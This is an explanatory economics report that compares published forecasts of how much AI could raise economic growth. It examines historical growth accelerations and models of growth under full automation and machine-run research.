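# How fast could an AI-driven economy grow? Forecasts of national output growth and the effect of restrictions

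## What the forecasts measure and how far apart they are

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services a country produces. In the United States it has averaged about 3 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that government agencies and private forecasters now typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Since 2023, economists, banks, research groups and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of how artificial intelligence will affect growth. These range from an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to the whole economy doubling every year.

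Budgets and pensions depend on which of these forecasts is closer to the truth, and so does the output lost by restricting AI. Governments can impose a development restriction, which bars building more capable systems (by capping computing power, for instance), or a deployment restriction, which limits where existing systems and robots may work. Either would reduce output slightly if AI would have added 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, and greatly if it would have added 20.

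### Output and productivity

Real gross domestic product, or real GDP, is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. The growth rate is the percentage by which real GDP rises in one year. Differences between growth rates are measured in percentage points, so a move from 2 to 3 percent is a rise of one point. Gross world product is the combined real GDP of all countries. GDP per head is real GDP divided by population, so a country whose population grows by 0.5 percent a year needs 0.5 percent GDP growth to keep GDP per head constant.

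Many forecasters of AI's economic effects estimate growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, instead of GDP growth. Adding the growth in hours worked gives roughly the growth of GDP. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) starts with productivity growth of about 1.7 percent a year through 2029 and adds about 0.3 points for a larger workforce, which gives GDP growth of 2.1 percent after rounding.

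Total factor productivity, or TFP, is narrower. It is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain: better methods rather than more workers or more machines. If 60 percent of income goes to labour and 40 percent to the owners of capital, the usual accounting is

growth of output = growth of TFP + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour.

A rise in TFP makes new machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them and output rises by more than TFP did. Once capital grows as fast as output, the equation implies that labour productivity grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by 0.6. TIME reported that researchers at the AI company Anthropic did the reverse conversion, from a gain of 1.8 points a year in labour productivity to 1.1 points of TFP, so both figures describe the same gain.

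The lowest well-known estimate is also smaller for TFP than for GDP. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) adds up savings on individual tasks and estimates that TFP will gain no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. His estimate for GDP over the same period is 1.1 to 1.6 percent, according to MIT.

### A higher level or a faster rate

A new technology can raise output to a higher level once, or it can raise the rate at which output grows from then on. Over a short period, the two look alike. Suppose AI raises what an economy can produce by 10 percent, spread evenly over ten years. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent for those ten years, then returns to 2 percent. After thirty years, output is 1.99 times its starting level, compared with 1.81 times without AI. If growth instead stayed at 3 percent for all thirty years, the growth figures for the first ten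 years would look the same, but output would end at 2.43 times its starting level.

Most of the low forecasts describe a rise in the level of output. For example, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model in September 2025, estimates that US output will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would otherwise have been, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. That averages 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first decade, about 0.07 over the next two decades and less than 0.04 after that.

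Some forecasters combine a one-time gain in the level of output with a lasting rise in its growth rate. The economist Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), quotes a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. They suppose that AI makes mental work 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy, which raises the level of output by 18 percent over ten years. They also add one percentage point of growth a year permanently, because AI helps researchers make discoveries faster. Cunningham lists the combined effect as 2.8 points a year, but this is right only for the first ten years. After that, the extra growth is one point a year.

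### Doubling times

For a growth rate g, written as a fraction, the time output needs to double is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 17.7 | 1.48 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.59 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 357 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 |

The growth rates in the lower rows are hard to picture because they compound. Ten years of 80 percent growth would multiply output by about 357. Even much lower rates would be a break with experience in rich countries. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economy growing at 7 percent, a rate the investment manager ARK Invest has called plausible, doubles every decade. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*,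 says ten years of 20 percent growth would bring about as much progress as ninety years at the twentieth century's 2 percent pace.

For this reason, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then calculating the growth that requires. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent.

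The highest growth rates in these forecasts are usually called explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) set the threshold at 30 percent a year for gross world product, about ten times the recent world rate, and later writers have used the same threshold.

### The published range

Cunningham's compendium lists fourteen forecasts, dated from March 2023 to September 2025, that range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) covers similar material and gives a range of 0.1 to 30 percent. Both are useful, but several of the numbers look different in the original papers.

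Both collections still list a ceiling of 0.71 percent for Acemoglu, from his April 2024 draft, which he later lowered to 0.66. This correction is trivial, but others matter more. The compendium lists Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, at 18 points of extra growth a year. In the paper, 18 percent is total growth, and the economy settles at that rate only after full automation, when machines can do every task in production at a competitive cost. Full automation takes twenty years in the baseline scenario. The 18 percent is calculated from four assumed parameters. It equals the productivity of capital (0.5) minus the rate at which people discount the future (0.04) and the rate at which machines wear out (0.10), all divided by a measure of how strongly people prefer steady consumption (2).

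The 30 percent at the top of both collections comes from *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI. Potlogea and Ho, two of its authors, explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that world growth in the model may pass 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of all tasks, and passes 30 percent only when it can do 50 to 70 percent. With default settings, the model produces 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and they present the results as qualitative. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of *GATE*, as saying that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

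In the best-known bank estimate, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) calculated for Goldman Sachs that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the ten years after widespread adoption. They did not say when those ten years would begin, and people who repeat the estimate often leave out the condition about adoption. When the bank's economists forecast growth by date, in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, they expected AI to add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034.

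The newest study, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), is from Anthropic's research institute. It calculates US growth under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI, but assigns no probabilities to them.

People who run or work in AI companies have named higher figures than most economists, usually in interviews and posts without a published calculation. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a possible future with 5 to 10 percent growth and 10 percent unemployment, according to Slashdot's news report *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared*. In February he told the *New York Times* that AI could bring growth of something like 10 to 15 percent. Moll and Imas cite that remark and the two that follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational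 Awareness* that growth of 30 percent a year or more was possible in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, though the words they quote don't include a doubling time.

In the table, a plus sign marks growth beyond what would have happened without AI; other figures are total growth. Entries from before 2025 are included for historical context. The OECD and International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures come from Cunningham's summaries.

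| Source | Date | Figure | Period | Place | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues | March 2023 (history) | just under +1.5 points, labour productivity | ten years after wide adoption | US | Yes, on adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in Cunningham | May 2023 (history) | +18% in level, and +1 point a year | level gain over ten years | US | Yes, on a 30% gain in mental work |
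| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 (history) | 18% | after full automation | advanced economy | Yes |
| Potlogea and Ho, on *GATE* | June 2025 | above 20% | when AI can do 30% of tasks | World | Yes |
| IMF, in Cunningham | April 2025 | +0.2 points, productivity | five years | Europe | No |
| OECD, in Cunningham | June 2025 | +0.4 to 1.3 points, labour productivity | about ten years | US, UK | Range of adoption scenarios |
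| Acemoglu | 2025 | at most +0.07 points, TFP | ten years | US | No |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | +0.15 points | to 2035 | US | No |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2025 | 2.1%, then 2.3% | 2025–2029, then early 2030s | US | No |
| Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | 2.5% (survey median) | medium run | US | No |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | the year to January 2030 | US | Yes, three scenarios |
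| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4–5% as a "reasonable baseline" | next 10–15 years | advanced economies | No |
| Aschenbrenner, essay, in Moll and Imas | 2024 (history) | 30% or more | decade ahead | not given | Statement, not a study |
| Amodei, in Slashdot | January 2026 | 5–10% | not given | not given | Statement, not a study |
| Amodei, in Moll and Imas | February 2026 | 10–15% | not given | not given | Statement, not a study |
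| Douglas, with Musk's endorsement, in Moll and Imas | 2026 | "doublings" | 2030s | not given | Statement, not a study |

### Why the figures do not line up

The figures in the third column can't be read as a scale of optimism, because they cover different periods and measure different quantities. AI Frontiers puts the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts at 25-fold, which is 18 divided by 0.71. But 0.71 percent is a ten-year total and 18 percent is an annual rate. The ratio of the annual rates is about 250, and even that compares TFP with GDP.

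The forecasts are also hard to compare because they cover different places. To draw them all on one chart, AI Frontiers applied each growth rate to US GDP, including Epoch AI's rate for the whole world and a McKinsey estimate for 47 countries. Where a source gave only the growth added by AI, AI Frontiers assumed 2 percent growth without it. The editors disclose these steps, and some such adjustment is unavoidable, but the chart's upper line still applies a simulation of the world economy to US GDP.

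Averages and peaks differ too. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US output at the start of 2030 is 40 percent above its level in mid-2026, or about 10 percent a year on average. The headline figure of 15.4 percent belongs to the last twelve months alone. (It is also a logarithmic change. By the ordinary definition of a growth rate it would be 16.6 percent.)

The forecasters differ most in what they assume AI can do. Acemoglu uses existing estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it saves on them. Hatzius and colleagues leave out jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI takes over mental work but that robots do not advance rapidly, which is partly why their forecast stops at 2030. Korinek and Suh assume that machines can do all work. Because the forecasts rest on different assumptions, an economist could accept all of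 them without contradiction.

The compendium's fourteen estimates are also not all independent. The Bank for International Settlements, which Cunningham lists at 2.5 points, assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and then worked out the effects. The IMF economists adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe.

The studies disagree less than the range suggests once they are separated into conditional and unconditional forecasts. Every study in the table with growth above 10 percent is conditional, meaning that its authors first assume AI can do a large share of all work. The unconditional forecasts of US growth range from 2 to 5 percent, mostly near the bottom of that range. The two groups are compatible if the assumed AI is unlikely to arrive within the forecast period. Someone who gave the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues a 5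 percent chance and the modest scenario a 95 percent chance would have a median forecast of 2.4 percent and an average of about 3.05 percent. A survey that reports only medians would not show this difference.

So the two questions are how likely such AI is and whether it would lead to growth of 10 percent or more. The evidence comes from the historical record, growth theory, data on tasks, simulations, the physics and engineering of production, and surveys and market prices. To estimate the effect of restrictions, economists draw on past regulation and on models in which they hold back part of the automation.

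## The historical record: past accelerations and the fastest growth seen

The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to Davidson's summary of his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For most of the two thousand years before that, it grew by less than a quarter of a percent a year. People who expect AI to multiply the growth rate often cite this acceleration as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on how large the acceleration was, how long it took and what caused it.

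### From near-stagnation to 3 percent

The standard figures come from *The World Economy* by the economic historian Angus Maddison, published by the OECD in 2001. The table gives average annual growth in percent.

| Period | World GDP | Population | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
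| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.85 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.91 | 1.92 | 2.93 |
| 1973–1998 | 3.01 | 1.66 | 1.33 |

World economic growth took five to nine decades from 1820 to rise from half a percent to 2 percent a year. It peaked at nearly 5 percent more than a century after 1820 and has been slower since. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which now maintains Maddison's data, also dates the world's acceleration to the years after 1820, though it finds pockets of growth earlier. Since 2000 the world economy has mostly grown by 3 to 4 percent a year.

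The early figures are educated guesses. According to notes republished by Our World in Data (2025), no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, and only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. The Maddison Project has income estimates for just 11 European countries for 1750 and five for the 1300s, according to *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*. Charts tend to hide this uncertainty. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024) shows a single line from the year 1 to 2022, but the series extends World Bank data backwards using growth rates from two older datasets. Even the choice of year for comparing prices between countries affects the estimates of income before 1940, as Bolt and van Zanden (2024) explain in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*.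 *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* warns against taking any figures from before 1850 too much at face value.

One argument for the acceleration barely depends on these data. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, takes it from a 1997 article by Lant Pritchett. Income per head cannot have grown fast for long before the nineteenth century, because earlier generations would then have had too little to survive on. Maddison put subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 dollars and average world income in 1820 at $667. If income had been growing before 1820 at its later average of 1.2 percent a year, it would have been below subsistence in the 1770s.

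Growth has accelerated, but the pattern of that acceleration is uncertain. Davidson notes that the data are compatible with roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, growth may have sped up continuously, or a new kind of economy may have replaced a slower one. Models based on these two possibilities give different forecasts.

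### Growth in separate eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the second possibility in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred output from population. Hanson assumed that output grows at a constant rate for a long time, until a faster-growing sector becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

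He tried one version that adds up four exponential curves and another that combines three, with an extra parameter for how abruptly one era gives way to the next.

| Era | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's preferred version, which has three curves, output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 145 times faster under industry than under farming. He also compared the earlier growth of animal brains with the growth of hunting populations, which gives a factor of about 150. If the next jump is as large as one of these three, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output would grow more than six-million-fold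 in a year.

The version with four curves fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. Yet the same procedure then gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 percent a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The forecast thus depends heavily on a choice that the data hardly constrain. Hanson's estimates of when the next era would begin also ranged from 1963, which was long past when he wrote, to 2162.

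World growth since then has been slower than the preferred version of Hanson's model implies. In that version, the economy is still moving from farming to industry and reaches the halfway point in 2020. The formula implies world growth of about 5.7 percent in that year, on its way to 11.6 percent. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only 3.7 percent a year. Dividing those 19 years by Hanson's factors still gives a doubling time of four to seven weeks, because nearly all the forecast speed comes from the assumption that jumps of this size recur.

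That assumption rests on two economic transitions and one biological one, and the speed of the hunting era depends on population estimates for two dates before 10,000 BCE. Hanson's defence is that the forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. In the abstract of another version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. (His later model of machine intelligence, which belongs to growth theory, gives a much lower rate.)

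### Growth that feeds on itself

If growth sped up continuously, the natural curve is a hyperbola. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 1,000 years, then 500, then 250. The times add up to 2,000 years, so output doubles infinitely often before a fixed date. More generally, if Y is output and T is that date,

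growth rate = s × Y^B, which leads to Y proportional to 1 / (T − t)^(1/B),

where t is the current year, and s and B are positive constants. The time left before T is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth tre­nds* puts B between 0.5 and 0.75 for the historical record, so an economy growing by 1 percent a year would be roughly 130 to 200 years from infinity.

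Growth might rise with population because more people have more ideas. A larger population finds better ways to farm sooner, which feeds a still larger population. The economist Michael Kremer found that population growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950, according to an essay by De Long at Equitable Growth. Kremer also compared five regions that were isolated from each other and found that their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE, according to Davidson. We would expect this if larger populations develop technology faster, though five regions are a small sample.

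In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. On a simple hyperbola, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so it should have grown from 3 billion in 1960 to 6 billion around 1993 and 12 billion around 2010. The 1993 figure was nearly right, but the population in 2010 was only about 7 billion. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist whom Gibbs interviewed, says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

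David Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy (2020) applies the same idea to economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by Maddison's $400 per person for subsistence. To allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, he added random shocks to the equation and simulated 10,000 possible histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. Starting from 2019, the median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the fitted equation is correct.

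Roodman tested the fit by finding where each observation fell in the range predicted from earlier data. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than smooth acceleration would predict. The four values since 1990 were all low in their predicted ranges.

Actual growth stopped rising in the 1960s, but it had been well above his fitted line after the war, so the shortfall appeared only decades later. The line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies a B of about 0.56 and growth of about 2.1 percent in 1960, 3.2 percent in 1990 and 6.6 percent in 2019. In 2026 the line is at about $130 trillion in 1990 dollars, whereas 3 percent growth since 2019 would put actual output near $90 trillion.

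The date at which extrapolated growth becomes infinite is just as unstable. AI Impacts calculated a date between 1700 and 2000 from data for the years 0 to 500, about 2100 from data for 500 to 1000, and the late twentieth century from data for 1300 to 1950. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* estimates 2052, give or take ten years. In a comment under the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who appears to be Roodman concedes that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

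The failure most likely happened because new ideas still made people richer, but higher incomes no longer led to more people who could have ideas. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in the richer countries, where people began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the feedback between income and ideas, since money would then buy researchers. The feedback explanation is more useful than the curve because it accounts for both the acceleration and its end. It also implies that any return of accelerating growth depends on whether machines can do the work of people, including research.

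When Roodman included natural resources that production depletes, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. He does not expect infinite output, and concludes that the long-run path is unstable and could go in either direction.

### Three points or a factor of ten

Davidson also argues in his report that because growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent, another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, has some precedent. Jones objects that the ratio depends on an arbitrary starting point. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite, yet nobody would conclude that infinite growth is possible. He argues that the data reliably show a rise of about 3 percentage points, and a rise of nearly 30 points has never happened.

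Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he imagined two economists in 1600 debating whether growth could ever reach 3 percent. One says growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. The other replies that it has risen by only 0.3 percentage points. The second economist is more careful but turns out to be wrong. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, to stop the ratio from becoming arbitrarily large.

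His rule does less than he hoped. It excludes Maddison's first millennium, when output rose by only 14 percent in total. It admits the period from 1000 to 1820, when output grew 0.22 percent a year and doubled about two and a half times. Modern growth is about 14 times as fast as that. But the rule also admits Hanson's farming and hunting eras, and modern growth is about 37 times as fast as growth in the farming era and almost 10,000 times as fast as growth in the hunting era.

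Jones's measure is stable, but it would have predicted later growth poorly. By 1820, growth had risen by about half a percentage point since the first millennium. Another rise of the same size would have brought it to about 1 percent, yet it was 2.1 percent by 1870–1913 and 4.9 percent after 1950. Neither way of extrapolating is reliable, which is unsurprising with so few accelerations to learn from. The record gives good reason not to treat 3 percent as a permanent ceiling, but no particular reason to expect 30 percent.

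Jones also objects to the scale of the change. By his rounded figures, 25 years of 30 percent growth per head would make people about 1,000 times richer, whereas Americans today have about 100 times the income needed to survive. Davidson answered that much early progress went into feeding more people instead of raising incomes, and Jones agreed that he may have overstated the comparison. Jones also conceded that such growth was more plausible for a limited period, perhaps a decade, than over the long run.

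### Steady growth through electricity and computers

The past century is the best-measured part of the record, and it contains no acceleration in the countries that use the most advanced methods. US GDP per head has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century. Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debate what this implies in *The Great Inflection* (2023). Clancy points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet each is hard to find on a chart of US growth. Machines also took over work throughout the period, from unloading ships to doing calculations, and growth still did not rise.

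Clancy explains this steady growth with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the tasks involved in innovation every year, which frees 1 percent of the workers to help with the rest, but new ideas get harder to find, so every task needs 1 percent more work each year. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent. In this account, growth would have fallen without electricity and computers. A forecast that extends the 2 percent trend therefore assumes a continuing supply of major inventions, and AI could be one of them without raising growth above 2 percent.

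Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, replies that earlier machines each replaced a narrow piece of human work and required costly changes around them. AI that could do everything a person does might take over many tasks at once, and investors could expand the supply of computing far faster than any human workforce grows. Clancy agrees that automating all tasks, or automating them much faster, would break the pattern, but he doubts either will happen, because he expects many small obstacles.

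If AI can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu estimated a 65 percent chance that growth would reach ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy estimated 10 to 20 percent. By the end of their discussion, Besiroglu thought anything between 25 and 75 percent was reasonable. The past century's steady growth supports Clancy's view as long as AI takes over tasks gradually. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly all tasks, since no earlier technology could.

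### The fastest national growth

Individual countries have grown much faster than the world or the United States. The table gives rounded rates from World Bank data, except those for the wartime United States, which come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

| Type | Country and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | Japan, 1960s average | about 10% |
| Catch-up | South Korea, 1973 | about 15% |
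| Catch-up | China, 1980–2010 average | about 10% |
| Catch-up | China, 1984 | about 15% |
| War mobilisation | United States, 1941, 1942 and 1943 | 18%, 19% and 17% |
| Oil discovery | Guyana, 2022 | about 63% |
| Oil discovery | Equatorial Guinea, 1997 | about 150% |
| Post-war rebound | Libya, 2012 | about 87% |

The three highest rates are the least informative about AI-driven growth. Guyana and Equatorial Guinea each had fewer than a million people when foreign companies began pumping oil from large offshore fields. An oil field that yields $5 billion a year raises the output of an $8 billion economy by 63 percent, but it would raise US output by less than 0.02 percent. The companies also brought in equipment and skills from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Libya's economy shrank by about half in 2011, during its civil war, so the 87 percent growth that followed still left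 output about 7 percent lower than before the war.

Catch-up growth is more informative because it lasted for decades and involved large populations. China's output grew about seventeenfold in thirty years, or about 10 percent a year, which is evidence that a huge economy can build factories, power stations and cities fast enough to sustain that rate. Besiroglu cites the East Asian cases as a reason not to dismiss high growth out of hand. But these countries were adopting methods already invented elsewhere, and their growth slowed as they caught up. Clancy adds that nobody attributes their growth to a sudden increase in intelligence.

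Davidson and Jones disagreed about whether AI could produce catch-up growth worldwide. Davidson calculated that raising everyone's spending to $1 million a year would multiply average income a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. Jones replied that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and that he had seen no argument for how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly. If Davidson is right, world growth could rise well above US growth until the poorer countries caught up.

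The American war economy, whose output rose by 64 percent in three years, is the closest case to a large country growing explosively at the technological frontier. But in 1940 official unemployment was still about 15 percent and many factories had spare capacity, so the government could raise production by putting idle people and machines to work. By 1943 unemployment was below 2 percent, and growth fell to 8 percent the next year. Output then shrank by about 12 percent in 1946, when the government stopped buying weapons. The war years show how quickly a rich country can redirect its industry when one buyer pays for everything, but not that it can keep growing at 17 percent once its workers and factories are fully employed.

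## Growth theory: what full automation would change

The American war boom faded once nearly everyone had a job. A similar shortage of workers is central to growth theory, because a country can build more machines by saving part of its output but can't build more workers. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek work out what would happen if machines could do the workers' jobs too.

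### Why growth now depends on technology

The standard model of production is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent a is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so the 40 percent in the earlier accounting equation means a = 0.4.

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. If capital's exponent in the production function is 0.4, doubling capital alone raises output by only 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), because a worker with two machines makes less use of the second than of the first.

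Suppose people invest a share s of output each year and a fraction d of the capital wears out. Then

growth of capital = s × Y/K − d.

Suppose an economy saves 25 percent of its output, produces output equal to a third of its capital stock each year, and loses 5 percent of that stock to wear each year, which are round numbers close to today's. Its capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. If labour and technology stay the same, this growth slows to zero, because each addition to the capital stock lowers output per unit of capital. Growth stops when that ratio has fallen from 0.33 to 0.2 and all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital. By then the economy has 2.3 times as much capital but only 41 percent more output.

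Lasting growth therefore needs more labour or better technology. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate, and the earlier accounting equation becomes

growth of output = growth of TFP / (1 − a) + growth of labour.

With TFP growth of 1 percent and labour growth of 0.5 percent, output grows by about 2.2 percent a year.

### Machines in place of workers

Now suppose machines can do everything a worker can, at a competitive cost. Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case in which machines and people are perfect substitutes, so that output is the sum of what each produces. As machines multiply, the human part becomes negligible and the production function shrinks to Y = A × K. A is now simply output per unit of capital, or, as Trammell and Korinek put it, the number of machines a machine can build in a year. Growth becomes

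growth of output = s × A − d.

With the same round numbers, this is again 3.3 percent, but the growth no longer dies out. A fixed number of workers doesn't have to be spread over more and more machines, so the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. Such an economy could grow by 3 percent a year indefinitely without any new ideas, but the world economy already grows at that rate. Explosive growth requires more saving, more output per unit of capital, or both.

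| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 11.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 28.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 30% |

Even a country that consumed nothing would fall just short of 30 percent at today's output per unit of capital.

The saving rate might well rise under full automation. Today the owner of a machine shares its output with the workers who use it and earns about 8 percent a year after wear. Under full automation the owner would keep all the output and, if output per unit of capital stayed the same, earn 28 percent. Trammell and Korinek point out that a higher return can raise or lower the saving rate, and that automation also moves income from people who live on wages to people who live on capital, who tend to save more. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth depends heavily on a high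 saving rate. With their figures for output per unit of capital and wear, the formula above implies that people save 56 percent of output. Combining their assumptions about savers with the round numbers used here gives 12 percent growth and a 52 percent saving rate.

Better technology would raise A, and growth would then speed up year after year. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Firms would also have more reason to improve machines, since a shortage of workers would no longer limit their output. But the speed-up can be slow. With a saving rate of 0.25, A must rise 4.2-fold before growth reaches 30 percent. That takes 144 years if A improves by 1 percent a year, and 29 years if it improves by 5 percent.

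Even under full automation, some inputs would stay fixed, especially land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If land keeps a 5 percent share and capital receives the rest, long-run output growth is TFP growth divided by 0.05, or 20 times TFP growth. TFP growth of 1 percent would then support output growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third.

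Growth would approach that 20 percent rate very slowly. With the round numbers above, it would be about 4 percent in the first year and take about eighty years to reach 10 percent. A long-run rate from this type of model is easy to mistake for a forecast of the decade after automation.

Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation could happen even if robots do not get cheaper. If technology keeps raising wages while the cost of a robot stays the same, a robot that is too expensive now will eventually be cheaper than a person. The argument requires only that machines able to do all work are possible at some price, and it does not include a date.

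### Research done by machines

So far A has risen at a rate taken from outside the model. Economists who want to explain that rate usually start from an equation for the production of ideas:

growth of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ.

R is research effort and c is a constant. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The parameter λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and is normally below 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

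For the growth rate of A to stay constant, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so the long-run growth rate of A is λ/β times that of research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 1/3 for the US economy. At that value, research effort must rise eightfold for every doubling of technology. If people do all the research, growth in research effort depends in the long run on population growth, and the shortage of people limits research as well as production.

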